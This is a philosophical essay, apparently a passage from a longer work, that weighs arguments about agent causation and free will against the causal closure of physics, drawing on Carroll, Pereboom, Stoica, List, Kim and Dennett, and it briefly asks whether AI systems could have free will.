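Papineau's case for closure relies on the history of science as well as on conservation. Newton's laws describe how forces change motion but do not limit what forces exist, so for a long time scientists could believe in a special mental force without contradicting physics. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz argued that energy conservation applied to living things as well as inanimate matter. Later physiologists and biochemists studied nerves and cells in increasing detail and found no sign of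 mental forces, or of the vital forces that some biologists had believed in. Papineau thinks this evidence became overwhelming only in the mid-twentieth century, which would explain why physicalism became popular among philosophers around then.

According to Gibb, Papineau argues that the conservation of energy and momentum establishes closure if there is no special mental energy. Gibb objects that this requires two further assumptions, and a dualist can reject either. One is that nothing can redistribute energy and momentum without supplying some. The other is that a non-physical thing could affect a physical system only by changing the amount or distribution of its energy or momentum.

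Cucu and Pitts show that the first assumption is harder to reject than it looks. Even a mind that redistributed energy in one brain at particular times would make the equations for that brain depend on time and place, so conservation would fail. The second assumption is more doubtful, because it leaves out agents who settle which of two outcomes with equal energy occurs.

The failure to find special forces is still evidence against them. If a strong mental force acted on nerve cells whenever people made decisions, physiologists would probably have noticed that the cells' electrical behaviour did not match their chemistry. But they could easily have missed a force that was very weak or acted only occasionally.

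### Carroll's argument from known physics

In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, the physicist Sean Carroll argues that there is no room for an extra force, however small. He relies on the Core Theory, which combines the standard model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for places where gravity is weak. The theory covers the electrons, quarks and forces that make up people and their surroundings, but not dark matter or the Big Bang.

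Experiments have confirmed the Core Theory for interactions in which particles exchange up to 10¹¹ electron volts of energy. Chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10² electron volts. The theory would fail to cover brains only if physicists had overestimated its range by a factor of more than a billion. There may be undiscovered particles and forces, but any that affected ordinary matter strongly enough to influence a neuron would already have shown up in experiments. Given the complete quantum state of a brain, the theory has an equation for what happens next. Carroll thinks we must either accept what the equation predicts or say how we would change it.

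An agent-causalist who follows Timothy O'Connor might reply that these experiments study a few particles at a time, whereas an agent's power emerges only when matter is organised as a brain. But in the Core Theory, as Carroll describes it, a field interacts only with other fields at the same point in space and time. An electron's behaviour depends on its immediate surroundings, and not on whether those surroundings are part of a brain or a battery. If Alice's brain as a whole had a power to redirect its electrons, the theory would be wrong about electrons, so we could not simply add her power to it.

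This makes an emergent power look much less plausible, but it does not prove that there is none. Like the argument from conservation, it assumes that nothing outside the theory acts on the particles. Carroll admits that we can't be certain of this, and he describes one way in which it could be false. Quantum mechanics assigns each possible outcome a of a measurement a number ψₐ, and the Born rule gives the probability of that outcome:

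p(a) = |ψₐ|²

Someone could propose a different rule,

p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ)

in which Mₐ stands for something mental. The new rule could change the rates of chemical reactions in Alice's brain without ever affecting an experiment that used only unconscious equipment. Carroll calls this a wild modification of physics. He says that a respectable version would have to specify what Mₐ is, how it changes and what the function f is. His targets are theories of consciousness, but it is reasonable to ask the same of agent-causalists, and Chisholm's remark that there can be no strict science of man suggests that he would have refused to answer.

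Some physicists take new laws of this kind seriously. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) gives "significant, if not overwhelmingly high" credence to undiscovered laws connected with consciousness, partly because of William James's argument that consciousness must affect what we do. But a law connecting consciousness with matter would not amount to agent causation, since the causes could be states of consciousness rather than the agent.

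### What scientists have measured in brains

Carroll's argument extends results from particle physics to brains. Page (2020) says in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* that a book by Carroll helped him realise there is "virtually no direct evidence" about whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. Physicists rarely do fundamental experiments inside them, because inanimate matter is easier to work with and does not feel pain.

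Page describes an effect that physicists could have missed. A conscious experience seems to involve many atoms at once. If whatever produces the experience also acted back on those atoms, a signal might cross part of the brain faster than light. It would arrive early by about 10 attoseconds (10⁻¹⁷ seconds) for a region three nanometres across, and by about 300 picoseconds (3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds) for one ten centimetres across. Nobody has looked for this with the sensitivity probably needed. Even without such a test, Page thinks that the effect is unlikely and that the simplest hypothesis is that consciousness does not act back on matter at all.

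Neuroscientists have come closest to estimating the probability of a choice in button-pressing experiments. Balaguer discusses one by John-Dylan Haynes, who asked people to press a left or a right button whenever they decided to. Seven to 10 seconds before people were conscious of deciding, brain scans showed activity that predicted which button they would press. These predictions were right at most 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Runyan, in *Including or Excluding Free Will*, gives a figure of 59 per cent for predictions made seconds ahead, and reports that predictions made milliseconds before the action are still wrong about 17 per cent of the time.

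Runyan argues that when the best model of something makes only probabilistic predictions, either the model leaves out a cause or what it describes is not fixed in advance. He suggests that the cause missing from models of the brain may be the person, and concludes that the causal closure of physics has no empirical support. He says the errors in these models' predictions are what we should expect if closure is false.

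But we should also expect prediction errors if closure is true. A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 700 trillion connections between them, and a scan shows only the combined activity of large groups of neurons. Predictions from such incomplete information would often be wrong even if the complete state S determined every choice. Since both hypotheses lead us to expect errors, the errors give us little reason to favour either. The 60 per cent figure measures how well researchers can predict choices from scans and is not an estimate of q.

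Balaguer offers an explanation on which most of the choices were undetermined. Suppose that 20 per cent of Haynes's subjects had unconsciously planned which button to press, and that the scans revealed their plans. If the predictions were always right about these people and right half the time about everyone else, their overall accuracy would be

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

which is what Haynes found. The activity was also in areas of the brain associated with forming and storing plans. Balaguer concludes that it is an open empirical question whether people have libertarian free will. For him, this comes down to whether some of our torn decisions, in which we have reasons for several options and choose without resolving the conflict, are undetermined in the right way.

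He seems right that neuroscience has not settled this, but settling it would not tell us whether premise 3 is true, because that premise requires only that physical causes fix the chances. To refute closure, neuroscientists would have to know the physical probabilities of people's choices and show that the choices departed from them.

### Dupré's incomplete causal order

The philosopher John Dupré doubts that there are any such probabilities to know. In *The Solution to the Problem of the Freedom of the Will* (1995), he rejects what he calls causal completeness, the view that a precise law governs how every situation develops. Quantum mechanics, as usually understood, gives precise probabilities instead of certainties, so it is still complete in this sense. Dupré thinks there is a complete causal truth about few situations, if any.

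Dupré argues that regular behaviour is rare in nature and difficult to produce. A car engine works because petrol explodes and pushes a piston. But someone who put petrol in coffee cans, stood toilet plungers in them and tied the handles to a broomstick would not have built an engine. Engineers have to add strong cylinders, piston rings, oil and a cooling system to prevent all the other things that exploding petrol might do. Physicists' most impressive regularities also come from elaborate machines. Human beings are highly organised too, and Dupré regards them as concentrations of causal power in a world where it is scarce.

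Dupré applies this to an electron in his finger as he reaches for a glass of water. If microphysical laws completely govern the electron, then either his intention depends on microphysical processes or it is an extraordinary coincidence that the electron goes where he intends his hand to go. Dupré denies that the laws completely govern the electron. He thinks it moves as it does because his hand carries it along, and that hands and people have causal powers as real as those of electrons.

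Dupré is right that nobody has derived the movement of a hand from the laws governing its particles. But the difficulty of building engines doesn't show that the causal order is incomplete, since an engine that seizes up because its oil has leaked obeys the same laws as one that runs smoothly. Causal closure doesn't require large objects to behave regularly or predictably; the motion of the inner planets, for example, is chaotic.

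Dupré also argues that we know Newton's laws to be false in general, because they hold only if nothing interferes. If we consider only gravity, we will wrongly predict that a nail under a strong magnet will stay on the table, but if we include magnetism, we can predict that it will rise. A defender of closure claims only that all the physical influences together fix the probabilities, and interference among them is no evidence against this. His other example is that physicists cannot solve Newton's equations for three or more bodies. They have no general formula, but they can calculate the motions step by step, as astronomers do when they simulate the solar system.

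His better point is that closure is a very strong claim and needs strong evidence. This matters less to a physicalist who uses only the razor of silence. If the causal order had gaps, some of Alice's movements would have no complete physical explanation, but we would still need a reason to think that Alice filled the gaps. And if people could move their electrons in ways that physical laws did not account for, the electrons ought to behave differently as a result.

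### Esfeld on laws that do not govern

In *Why determinism in physics has no implications for free will* (2019), Michael Esfeld accepts that physical laws are universal and might be deterministic, but argues that they would still not threaten free will because they only summarise how things move. On his view, the world consists of particles and the changing distances between them, and the laws are the simplest and most informative description of those changes over the whole history of the universe. When a person chooses to move her hand, the hand's movement is therefore part of what determines the laws.

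Determinism then means that a description of the universe at one time, together with the laws, entails a description of it at any other time, earlier or later. Today's state and deterministic laws entail what happened yesterday, but nobody thinks that today's state made yesterday's events happen. So the fact that yesterday's state and the laws entail today's state is no reason to think that yesterday's state, or the laws, forced Alice to take coffee.

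If Alice had taken tea, the best summary would have been slightly different. Esfeld thinks the laws could have stayed the same while the initial values of some quantities, such as the wave function of the universe, were different. He regards these quantities as part of the summary too, so their correct values depend on everything that ever happens, including what Alice does. This is his answer to van Inwagen's Consequence Argument, which relies on the premise that what happened before we were born is not up to us. Esfeld also denies that indeterminism would help anyone who found determinism threatening, because if our decisions cannot influence the laws or the initial state, they cannot influence the probabilities either.

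Not everyone who rejects the threat agrees with him about closure. *Causality, Free, Will, and Divine Action* (von Wachter, 2019) describes an exchange in which von Wachter defended the causal openness of the physical world. Esfeld replied that we can know closure through the laws of nature, provided we take it as a claim about what happens and not about what must happen.

Esfeld's argument may succeed against van Inwagen, but the argument from parsimony does not depend on laws forcing anyone to do anything. Even if the laws are only a summary, a physicalist can ask why we should add agent causation to a world the summary already covers. Esfeld's own reasoning makes this question harder to answer. He compares explaining attraction by mass to the explanation in Molière's play that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue". He says mass is just whatever makes objects attract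 one another, so positing it as a real property explains nothing. If that is a good reason to do without mass, it is hard to see why we should accept an irreducible power to settle choices, which we describe only by saying that it settles them. Esfeld says his argument works for any conception of free will, but it removes only one objection to agent causation, and someone who adopted his standards would probably find another.

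### Choices that depart from the probabilities

If closure fails and Alice's free choices depart from q, the departure should be detectable in principle. *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014) argues that if the particles in your body obey the laws of physics, your soul has no effect on them, and that if your soul pushes them around, physicists could study it as they have studied other new forces. Stoica makes a similar point about Descartes. If a mind acts through gaps in the physical chain of causes, mind and matter together form a larger system with its own laws, and we can ask about that system everything we asked about the physical one. An agent-causalist can reply that no laws govern agents, but the particles would still do something that physics did not predict.

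In *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, Pereboom imagines a large class of possible actions, each with a physical component whose probability, given what came before, is about 0.32. Physical laws lead us to expect these components to occur close to 32 per cent of the time.

To see how precise this expectation is, suppose there are 10,000 independent occasions for such actions. The expected number is 3,200, with a standard deviation of

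√(10,000 × 0.32 × 0.68) ≈ 47

By chance alone, the total would fall between 3,100 and 3,300 about 97 per cent of the time. If people's free choices raised the probability from 0.32 to 0.35, the expected total would be 3,500, more than six standard deviations above the chance average. If they raised it only to 0.33, the expected excess would reach three standard deviations only after about 20,000 occasions.

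Nobody has found that human actions depart from the probabilities physics gives them, but nobody has tested this either, because no one knows the physical probability of even one human action. The lack of a known departure is therefore weak evidence on its own, since we would be unlikely to find one without a test. The success of the Core Theory elsewhere gives physicalists better evidence, because a departure would require otherwise accurate laws to fail in brains.

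An agent might also hide a departure from the physical probabilities by making an action more probable on some occasions and less probable on others. If free choices raised the probability to 0.42 on half of the occasions and lowered it to 0.22 on the other half, the expected total would still be 3,200. Researchers could discover this if they could tell the two halves apart by something observable, such as the reasons people later gave. Otherwise, the results would look exactly like chance.

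### Choices that always match

The agent-causalist can say instead that free choices always match the physical probabilities. Pereboom thinks this would be a wild coincidence. If agents settle what happens and physical laws do not govern their choices, it is hard to see why they would choose an action 32 per cent of the time when physics gives it a probability of 0.32. The problem is worse under determinism, because every free choice would have to be the one that physical laws had already guaranteed, even though the agent could have made another.

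O'Connor's theory, on which an agent's reasons give her a certain probability of causing each intention, may avoid the coincidence. Suppose state S gives Alice a probability of 0.32 of causing the intention to have coffee. If she is in states like S many times, her causing this intention about 32 per cent of the time is no more surprising than half of a large number of radioactive atoms decaying within their half-life.

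This removes the coincidence by making the agent's behaviour follow from the same physical state that fixes q. But Alice then makes no difference that anyone could detect, just as in the theory that her power gave coffee a probability of exactly 1/2 in each of her 20 choices. The proposal also conflicts with Pereboom's view that an agent who chose freely would not be subject to the laws of nature.

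Markosian's compatibilist theory avoids the coincidence too. Pereboom accepts that if the laws and agent causation are both deterministic, the laws might govern every case of agent causation. He is willing to use this kind of agent causation to explain what it is to act, although he doesn't think it would make people morally responsible. But this kind of agent causation makes no detectable difference either.

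Chisholm came close to conceding this when he admitted that no event inside an agent distinguishes her causing something from its just happening. He replied that every theory of causation has the same problem, because if one event causes another, no third event distinguishes this from one merely following the other.

The two problems are less alike than Chisholm suggests. We can often find evidence that one event causes another by looking at what happens without the first. For example, we can test whether striking a match causes it to light by comparing matches that we strike with similar ones that we don't. We can have no such evidence that Alice contributes something beyond S, because S includes her whole body, so we cannot remove her and keep S the same.

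Chisholm's reply works better against a physicalist who thinks that striking a match forces it to light, beyond the fact that such events reliably go together. No experiment could reveal this forcing, so Esfeld leaves it out. A physicalist who applies the razor consistently should perhaps leave it out too, but that wouldn't be a reason to add agent causation.

### Replaying a choice

Van Inwagen's replay argument is a form of the luck objection. In Balaguer's version, Ralph is torn between chocolate pie and apple pie, and chooses one. God then returns the universe to its state just before the decision 100 times, letting events continue each time. If the decision is undetermined and the options are equally probable, Ralph will choose each pie about 50 times. Which pie he chose the first time therefore seems to be a matter of luck, and it is hard to see how he controlled the choice.

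Balaguer answers that Ralph can choose differently in different replays and still be the one who chooses in each. If he is torn, we should expect this. An agent-causalist can give a similar answer, which fits O'Connor's view that an agent's reasons leave her decision open. In every replay, Ralph has the same power and reasons, and he exercises control by causing a decision. Pereboom develops a reply of this kind. The event of Ralph's causing the decision for chocolate occurs only in the replays in which he takes chocolate. But Ralph most fundamentally causes the decision, not the event of his causing it, so Pereboom thinks the variation in that event need not deprive Ralph of control.

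Whether or not this explains how Ralph could be in control, it doesn't help us find out whether he agent-causes anything. The physical state before the choice is the same each time, so we could detect his contribution only from the choices he makes. If he took chocolate in about half of a million replays, the results would be the same as if an undetermined event in his brain had decided. If he took it in 70 per cent of them although q was 1/2, we would have evidence that physical causes did not fix the probability. The replays therefore leave the same two possibilities as before: either his choices depart from q, or nobody could detect his contribution.

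### Stoica's unfinished beginning

Stoica proposes that Alice could make a real difference without breaking any physical law, even in a deterministic universe, because the initial conditions may contain blanks. Physicists usually assume that these conditions are complete from the start and that the laws then produce everything else. But at any time, many possible beginnings of the universe are compatible with everything anyone has observed so far. Some lead to Alice choosing coffee and others to her choosing tea. By choosing coffee, she fills in some of the blanks and rules out the beginnings that lead to tea.

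Each of the remaining initial states leads to Alice taking coffee without any break in the physical laws. If Stoica's imaginary experimenter later reconstructed what had happened in her brain, he would find an unbroken chain of physical causes. Alice would still be a prime mover in Chisholm's sense, because nothing made her settle what the initial state left open in the way she did.

Stoica developed this idea from John Wheeler's suggestion that what we choose to measure now helps determine what we can say about the past. Nicolas Gisin similarly argues that physical quantities cannot have infinitely many exact digits, and that the missing digits get filled in over time. Stoica thinks that in the many-worlds interpretation, a choice could remove some future branches, perhaps leaving only one.

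The proposal avoids a direct conflict with closure by denying that S is complete before Alice chooses. Until then, there is no full physical state from which to calculate what she will do. Once she has chosen, the full state exists and gives her choice a probability of 1. Stoica says we can think of this as the present affecting the past. We can also think of the universe as a four-dimensional whole whose parts have to fit together, with some of the constraints coming from later times.

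He argues that the beginning of the universe was unusual in any case. Most possible quantum states that contain records, such as memories or instrument readings, contain records of things that never happened. For our records to be reliable, the initial conditions must have been restricted much more severely than physicists usually suppose, and perhaps in ways that depend on later experiments. This makes a connection between the beginning and later events less strange, but it doesn't show that anyone's choices create that connection.

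The problem of coincidence also returns. Physicists have found that the outcomes of quantum measurements occur with the frequencies given by the Born rule. Suppose people's choices settle what physics leaves open, and this affects quantum events in their brains. If those events still follow the rule, we need to know why free choices produce the right frequencies. If they don't, the departure should be detectable.

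Stoica's proposal is also unparsimonious. It keeps the known laws, but it adds an initial state with blanks in it, a way for later events to fill them, and agents who do this. Esfeld's view assumes less. He also thinks that some initial values depend on what people later do, but only because those values belong to a summary of everything that happens, so he needs neither blanks nor prime movers. Stoica's question to Chisholm also applies to his own proposal, since the experimenter could not tell whether Alice had filled in a blank or it had been filled by chance.

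Stoica accepts that we can't infer such additions from the physics, and he calls them metaphysical assumptions. He set out to show that free will is compatible with physical laws, so the assumptions only need to be consistent with those laws. To justify adding them, someone would have to find something about Alice that we can't explain without them, and the movements of her particles won't provide it.

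## Whether explaining people requires free will

Physics might account for every movement of Alice's hand without explaining much about why she took coffee. We would normally explain that by mentioning what she wanted, what else she could have had and what she decided. This suggests an objection to premise 4, the claim that nothing else we know of needs agent causation. Perhaps we need free will to explain people, even if we don't need it to explain particles.

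### List's argument

Christian List describes asking one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and, the next day, asking another to take him to King's Cross, and each driver does so. With enough data, a physicist might explain each journey by following the signals in the driver's nerves and the workings of the car, but it would be very hard to say in physical terms what the two journeys had in common. This is easy to say in ordinary terms, because each driver understood where List wanted to go, had a reason to take him there, and formed an intention to do it.

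List thinks a person has free will if she meets three conditions. She must be an intentional agent, meaning she pursues goals based on her beliefs. She must have alternative possibilities, meaning more than one action is open to her. And she must have causal control, meaning her mental states, especially her intentions, cause what she does. He accepts that nobody will find any of these by looking at particles, but that doesn't show they are unreal, because unemployment is real and nobody will find it in quantum mechanics either.

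His argument has two premises.

1. Our best explanations of human behaviour describe people as agents who choose between alternative possibilities and control what they do. The explanations cannot do without this description, which is compatible with the rest of science.
2. If our best explanations of something cannot do without certain things or properties, and these are compatible with the rest of science, we are provisionally justified in believing that they are real.

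List concludes that we are provisionally justified in believing in free will. He would give up this conclusion if psychologists came to explain behaviour with a deterministic theory that mentions no choices, which he accepts might happen one day.

A physicalist who relies on Occam's razor cannot easily reject the second premise. He wants to leave out agent causation because we do not need it to explain anything, so he should be willing to keep what we do need. (Some philosophers defend the existence of numbers in a similar way.) The first premise is easier to dispute. Almost everyone agrees that economists and historians have to treat people as having goals and beliefs, but it is less obvious that they have to treat the future as open, or that doing so is compatible with physics.

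### One physical future and two possible choices

List's case for compatibility depends on how psychological states relate to physical ones. He holds that psychological states supervene on physical states, which means that two people cannot differ psychologically without differing physically. But many physical states can realise the same psychological state, just as many different arrangements of molecules have the same average energy of motion, and so the same temperature.

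As a simple model, suppose that four physical states of Alice and her surroundings at 11:59 all count as her being undecided between coffee and tea, and that a deterministic law leads from each of them to one state at noon.

| Physical state at 11:59 | Psychological state at 11:59 | Physical state at noon | Psychological state at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | undecided | q₁ | choosing coffee |
| p₂ | undecided | q₂ | choosing coffee |
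| p₃ | undecided | q₃ | choosing coffee |
| p₄ | undecided | q₄ | choosing tea |

Let f(p) be the physical state that the law produces from p, and let σ(p) be the psychological state that p realises. To find what can follow a psychological state M, we take every physical state that realises M, apply the law to each, and note the psychological states that result:

F(M) = {σ(f(p)) : σ(p) = M}

In this model,

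F(undecided) = {choosing coffee, choosing tea}

Each physical state has exactly one successor, but the psychological state has two, so determinism is true of the physical states and false of the psychological ones. The opposite can also happen. Suppose that only p₁, p₂ and p₃ counted as being undecided, and that p₁ could lead by chance to either q₁ or q₂. The physics would then be indeterministic, but an undecided Alice would always choose coffee.

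List concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether the world is deterministic without specifying a level of description. Physical determinism rules out alternative possibilities for Alice's particles, but whether Alice herself has any is a question for psychology and the social sciences.

List argues that having several options does not make Alice's choice random. Decision theorists distinguish the options she could choose from the one she will choose, and she often has an intelligible reason for choosing it. On List's view, she controls her choice of coffee if she endorses it, she could have chosen tea, and her intention makes the difference to what she does.

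### Is this only ignorance?

The biologist Jerry Coyne, in *Once more* (2019), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, objects that a person about to choose is in one physical state, not several, and that this state has only one future. He gives the example of a robber pointing a gun at a cashier who refuses to hand over the money. The particles in the two brains and their surroundings determine whether the robber will shoot. In the model, if Alice is in state p₂, then

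σ(f(p₂)) = choosing coffee

and tea is not a possibility. It seemed to be one only because the word "undecided" does not tell us which physical state she is in. On this view, List has mistaken our ignorance of her physical state for a freedom that she has.

Coyne also calls List a dualist. This is unfair because List holds that Alice's physical state fixes her psychological state. But the objection does not depend on that charge.

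List answers that this objection only repeats what he has already accepted, that the physical level is deterministic. Indeterminism at the psychological level means that Alice's psychological state leaves more than one future open, and this definition does not refer to her exact physical state. He adds that there may be no bottom level at which to settle the matter. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that there could, without contradiction, be an endless series of levels in which the even-numbered ones are deterministic and the odd-numbered ones are indeterministic. That possibility does not help Alice much, because if her choices belonged to an odd-numbered level, the even-numbered level just below it would still fix them.

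Taylor Cyr and Parker Gilley develop a similar objection in *No Easy Compatibilism*. They think List's model is just like a video game in which several different strings of code can produce the same scene on the screen. The player seems able to bring about either of two later scenes, but the code now running leads to only one of them. A player who found this out would rightly conclude that the other had never been available.

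They also defend the Consequence Argument against List's charge that it confuses two levels by asking whether people have a choice about physical facts. People plainly have a choice about some physical facts, such as whether there is beer in the fridge and perhaps, by pressing a button, whether there is an electron in the collider at CERN. So we can ask whether Alice has any choice about the state of her particles at noon. If she has none, and that state guarantees that she takes coffee, she has no choice about taking coffee.

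Cyr and Gilley conclude that List has not avoided the difficulty compatibilists usually face. For Alice to choose tea in the model, either the past would have to have been different, with Alice in p₄ at 11:59, or the laws would have to be different, so that p₂ led to tea. Traditional compatibilists accept one or the other and try to make it plausible. According to Cyr and Gilley, List is also committed to one or the other but does not argue for it. In a related objection, John Daniel Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, uses an example he calls the atomic slit case to argue that physical information does bear on what an agent can do. *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism* also questions whether List's possibilities really differ from those of ordinary compatibilists.

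The critics seem right that Alice cannot choose tea if we hold everything physical fixed. List can accept that, because he claims only that choosing tea is possible given her psychological state. His argument depends on which kind of possibility the social sciences need.

Some philosophers have suggested that these sciences need only options that people imagine they have. List points out that decision theorists distinguish the options available to someone from her "consideration set", the ones she pays attention to. If tea is on the menu and Alice doesn't notice it, it is still one of her options. This answers the suggestion well, but a traditional compatibilist can draw the same distinction. Tea is available because Alice would have got it if she had asked for it, and champagne is unavailable because the café doesn't sell it. An economist who predicts that she will switch to tea if the price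 of coffee doubles needs to know what she would do in different circumstances, but he doesn't need to assume that she might switch even if the circumstances were exactly the same.

List thinks this conditional account weakens free will because it leaves out the genuinely open options we take ourselves to have when we deliberate. But this objection appeals to how we think of ourselves rather than to what economics can explain. The social sciences support alternative possibilities of some kind, but probably not the more demanding kind that List wants. Many compatibilists think the less demanding kind is enough for free will.

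### The exclusion argument

List's third condition, causal control, faces a separate objection, originally from Jaegwon Kim. In *My brain made me do it*, List and Menzies (2017) restate it as an argument against free will.

1. An action is free only if the agent's mental states cause it.
2. Anything that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause at the same time.
3. Mental states are not identical to physical states, but supervene on them.
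4. If something has a sufficient physical cause, it has no other cause at the same time, except when independent causes coincide.

So there are no free actions.

The second premise is a form of causal closure, and the fourth is the exclusion principle, a version of which Buckareff used against agent causation. The principle makes an exception for independent causes, but Alice's intention to have coffee is not independent of her brain state, because that state guarantees that she has the intention. If the brain state is enough to move her hand, the principle therefore implies that her intention does not cause the movement.

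This is very close to the argument from parsimony. As List notes, people who use the exclusion argument appeal to the principle that we should not posit more causes than necessary. A physicalist who removes Alice from the list of causes on these grounds has to explain why he does not also remove her intentions, headaches and fears. If he cannot, the principle rules out so many causes that we should probably distrust it.

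Kim's own solution is to reject the third premise and identify mental states with physical ones. List and Menzies think this is a mistake, because different brain states can realise the same mental state. They reject the fourth premise instead, by distinguishing two ideas of causation. On one, a cause produces its effect by some force or power, as when one billiard ball pushes another. On the other, a cause makes a difference to whether the effect occurs, so that two conditions hold:

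If C were to occur, E would occur.

If C were not to occur, E would not occur.

Something can be sufficient for an outcome without making a difference to it. If a man takes a contraceptive pill, that is enough, in a trivial sense, to ensure that he won't become pregnant, but it is not the reason he doesn't. List and Menzies also consider a flask that breaks because the water in it is boiling. The exact motion of the water molecules was sufficient to break the flask, but it didn't make the difference, because the flask would have broken anyway if the molecules had moved slightly differently and the water had still been boiling. The boiling did make the difference, because the flask would have survived without it.

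Alice's case works in the same way. Suppose that the neural states n₁, n₂ and n₃ would each realise an intention to have coffee and make her reach for the left-hand cup. A fourth state, n₄, would realise an intention to have tea and make her reach for the other cup. She is in n₂. If she had not been, she might easily have been in n₁ or n₃ and still have taken coffee, so the exact neural state fails the second condition. If she had not intended to have coffee, she would have been in n₄ and taken tea, so her intention meets both conditions. The neural state is sufficient for her taking coffee, but her intention makes the difference, so the fourth premise is false.

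The result depends on what we are trying to explain. If n₁, n₂ and n₃ would move her hand along slightly different paths, the exact neural state makes the difference to which path it takes, and the intention does not. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2008), List and Menzies therefore treat the exclusion principle as contingent, true in some cases and false in others. They think we can find out by experiment which states make a difference. Benjamin Libet found in 1983 that brain activity leading to a movement began several hundred milliseconds before people were aware of intending to move. List argues that this activity probably does not make the difference to whether they move, partly because they can still call off the movement after the activity has begun.

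A physicalist might object that we have compared the intention with the wrong neural state. The broader state of being in n₁ or n₂ or n₃ meets both conditions as well as the intention does. List replies that an intention has infinitely many possible realisers and that we could hardly ever enumerate or define them all in physical terms. He supports this with a counting argument. A language has only countably many expressions, meaning we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. But if a system has infinitely many possible states, there are uncountably many sets of those states, so almost all of them have no finite description.

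This shows that a set picked at random would almost certainly have no physical description. But the words "intends to have coffee" do not pick out a set at random, and the vocabulary of psychology is countable too. Temperature, for example, has infinitely many realisers but a short physical definition. Intentions may be much messier than temperature, as List expects, but counting descriptions cannot establish that. It also doesn't matter much whether intentions have a physical description. If someone found one for exactly the states that realise Alice's intention, it would be another way to describe a cause of her action, and would give no reason to think that her intention had no effect.

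Kim could also say that a real cause has to produce its effect. List and Menzies answer that experiments give scientists evidence of what makes a difference, and that it takes a leap of faith to infer some further causal "oomph". This seems the right answer for a physicalist, who can keep Alice's intention because it makes a difference we can test for.

### Useful descriptions and real things

A sceptic can accept that we cannot explain people without mentioning their intentions and still deny that intentions exist. Perhaps intentions are a convenient fiction for creatures who cannot keep track of all the particles. Dennett (1991) answers this in *Real Patterns* with a test for whether a pattern is real. A pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list.

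His example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Reporting every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular black bars with a few errors, we can describe the bars and then give the errors. According to information theory, when each dot has an independent probability p of being wrong, the errors take on average about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

Specifying the errors takes about 73 bits at an error rate of 1 per cent and about 730 at 25 per cent, so describing the bars still saves bits. At 50 per cent it takes 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing and, by Dennett's test, there are no bars in the picture.

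Dennett applies the test to John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid is on or off, and one rule determines its next state. If exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it is on at the next step. Otherwise it is off. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. Someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be without working out the state of every cell, although gliders aren't part of the rule. An arrangement of roughly ten trillion cells could work as a computer that played chess, and an observer who recognised this could predict its next move by working out the best move.

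We predict one another in the same way. If you throw a brick at someone, you can be fairly sure he will duck. It would be hopeless to predict this by tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from his eyes to his muscles. Dennett concludes that beliefs and desires are real patterns in what people do. Sean Carroll thinks known physics covers everything in the brain, and in a conversation with List on Carroll's website, Preposterous Universe, he likewise says that we should talk about free will at the level of people.

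Dennett calls his position mild realism, but some philosophers think it isn't realist enough. He allows that two people might see different patterns in the same data, and that both patterns could be real if each person made money by betting on them. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that this notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support realism about the mind, and that Dennett avoids saying exactly how the mental level relates to the physical one.

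Dennett's test answers the charge that intentions are fictions useful only to the ignorant, though Engel may be right that a stronger realism about the mind needs more than this. A shorter description of the data exists "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so the pattern does not depend on what anyone knows. Even if Laplace's demon could predict both taxi drivers from their particles, they would still have something in common.

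The test gives less support to List's open alternatives. Alice's tastes and beliefs let us summarise years of her behaviour in a few sentences. Adding that she could have chosen differently each time, with her tastes, beliefs and circumstances exactly the same, would not make the summary shorter or more accurate.

### Agency in biology and in machines

Some recent defenders of agency start from biology rather than the social sciences. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) counts something as an agent if it controls what it does and chooses based on its own goals or reasons. Potter thinks agency comes in degrees: someone who steals bread to feed a starving family has some control over what he does, but less than someone who steals it for fun. Potter draws on thermodynamics and systems biology to propose eight criteria that together describe a system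 that is itself a cause of its actions. Potter also argues that what a signal means to an organism explains the organism's behaviour better than the particular neural activity that carries the meaning. List and Menzies make a similar claim about intentions.

List wants an account of free will that holds whatever physicists discover about determinism, whereas Potter argues that modern physics does not support the idea that our choices were fixed in advance, and that more than one action is physically open to a person who is deliberating. Potter also rejects some claims about agency. Several biologists have written that organisms purposively control their own development, and Potter concludes that the evidence does not support this if they mean it literally.

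Potter calls this power of whole organisms "agent causation" and insists there is nothing mysterious about it. But Chisholm probably would not have recognised it as agent causation. If an organism counts as a cause because of how its parts are organised and what they do together, a physicalist can accept everything Potter says about it. If its power goes beyond that, it faces the same difficulty as O'Connor's emergent power, since the particles in the organism would have to behave differently from particles elsewhere.

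In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) applies his three conditions to artificial intelligence. He argues that a machine has free will if we have good explanatory reasons to regard it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does, even if its algorithms are deterministic and it is not conscious. He excludes thermostats and chess computers, because we can explain them at least as simply without mentioning choices, and he does not claim that any present system qualifies. In effect, he applies his own version of Occam's razor, because he credits a machine with free will only where the explanation needs it. He also quotes Dennett's remark that people are made of "mindless robots and nothing else". An AI system could therefore pass the test with nothing beyond its hardware and software, and Alice could likewise pass it with nothing beyond her physical parts.

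### What this means for agent causation

If List's argument succeeds, Alice has free will, but this is not agent causation as libertarians understand it. His third condition requires her mental states to cause her actions, which is event causation. List and Menzies briefly consider the view that something about the agent other than her mental states causes a free action, but set it aside as "metaphysically mysterious".

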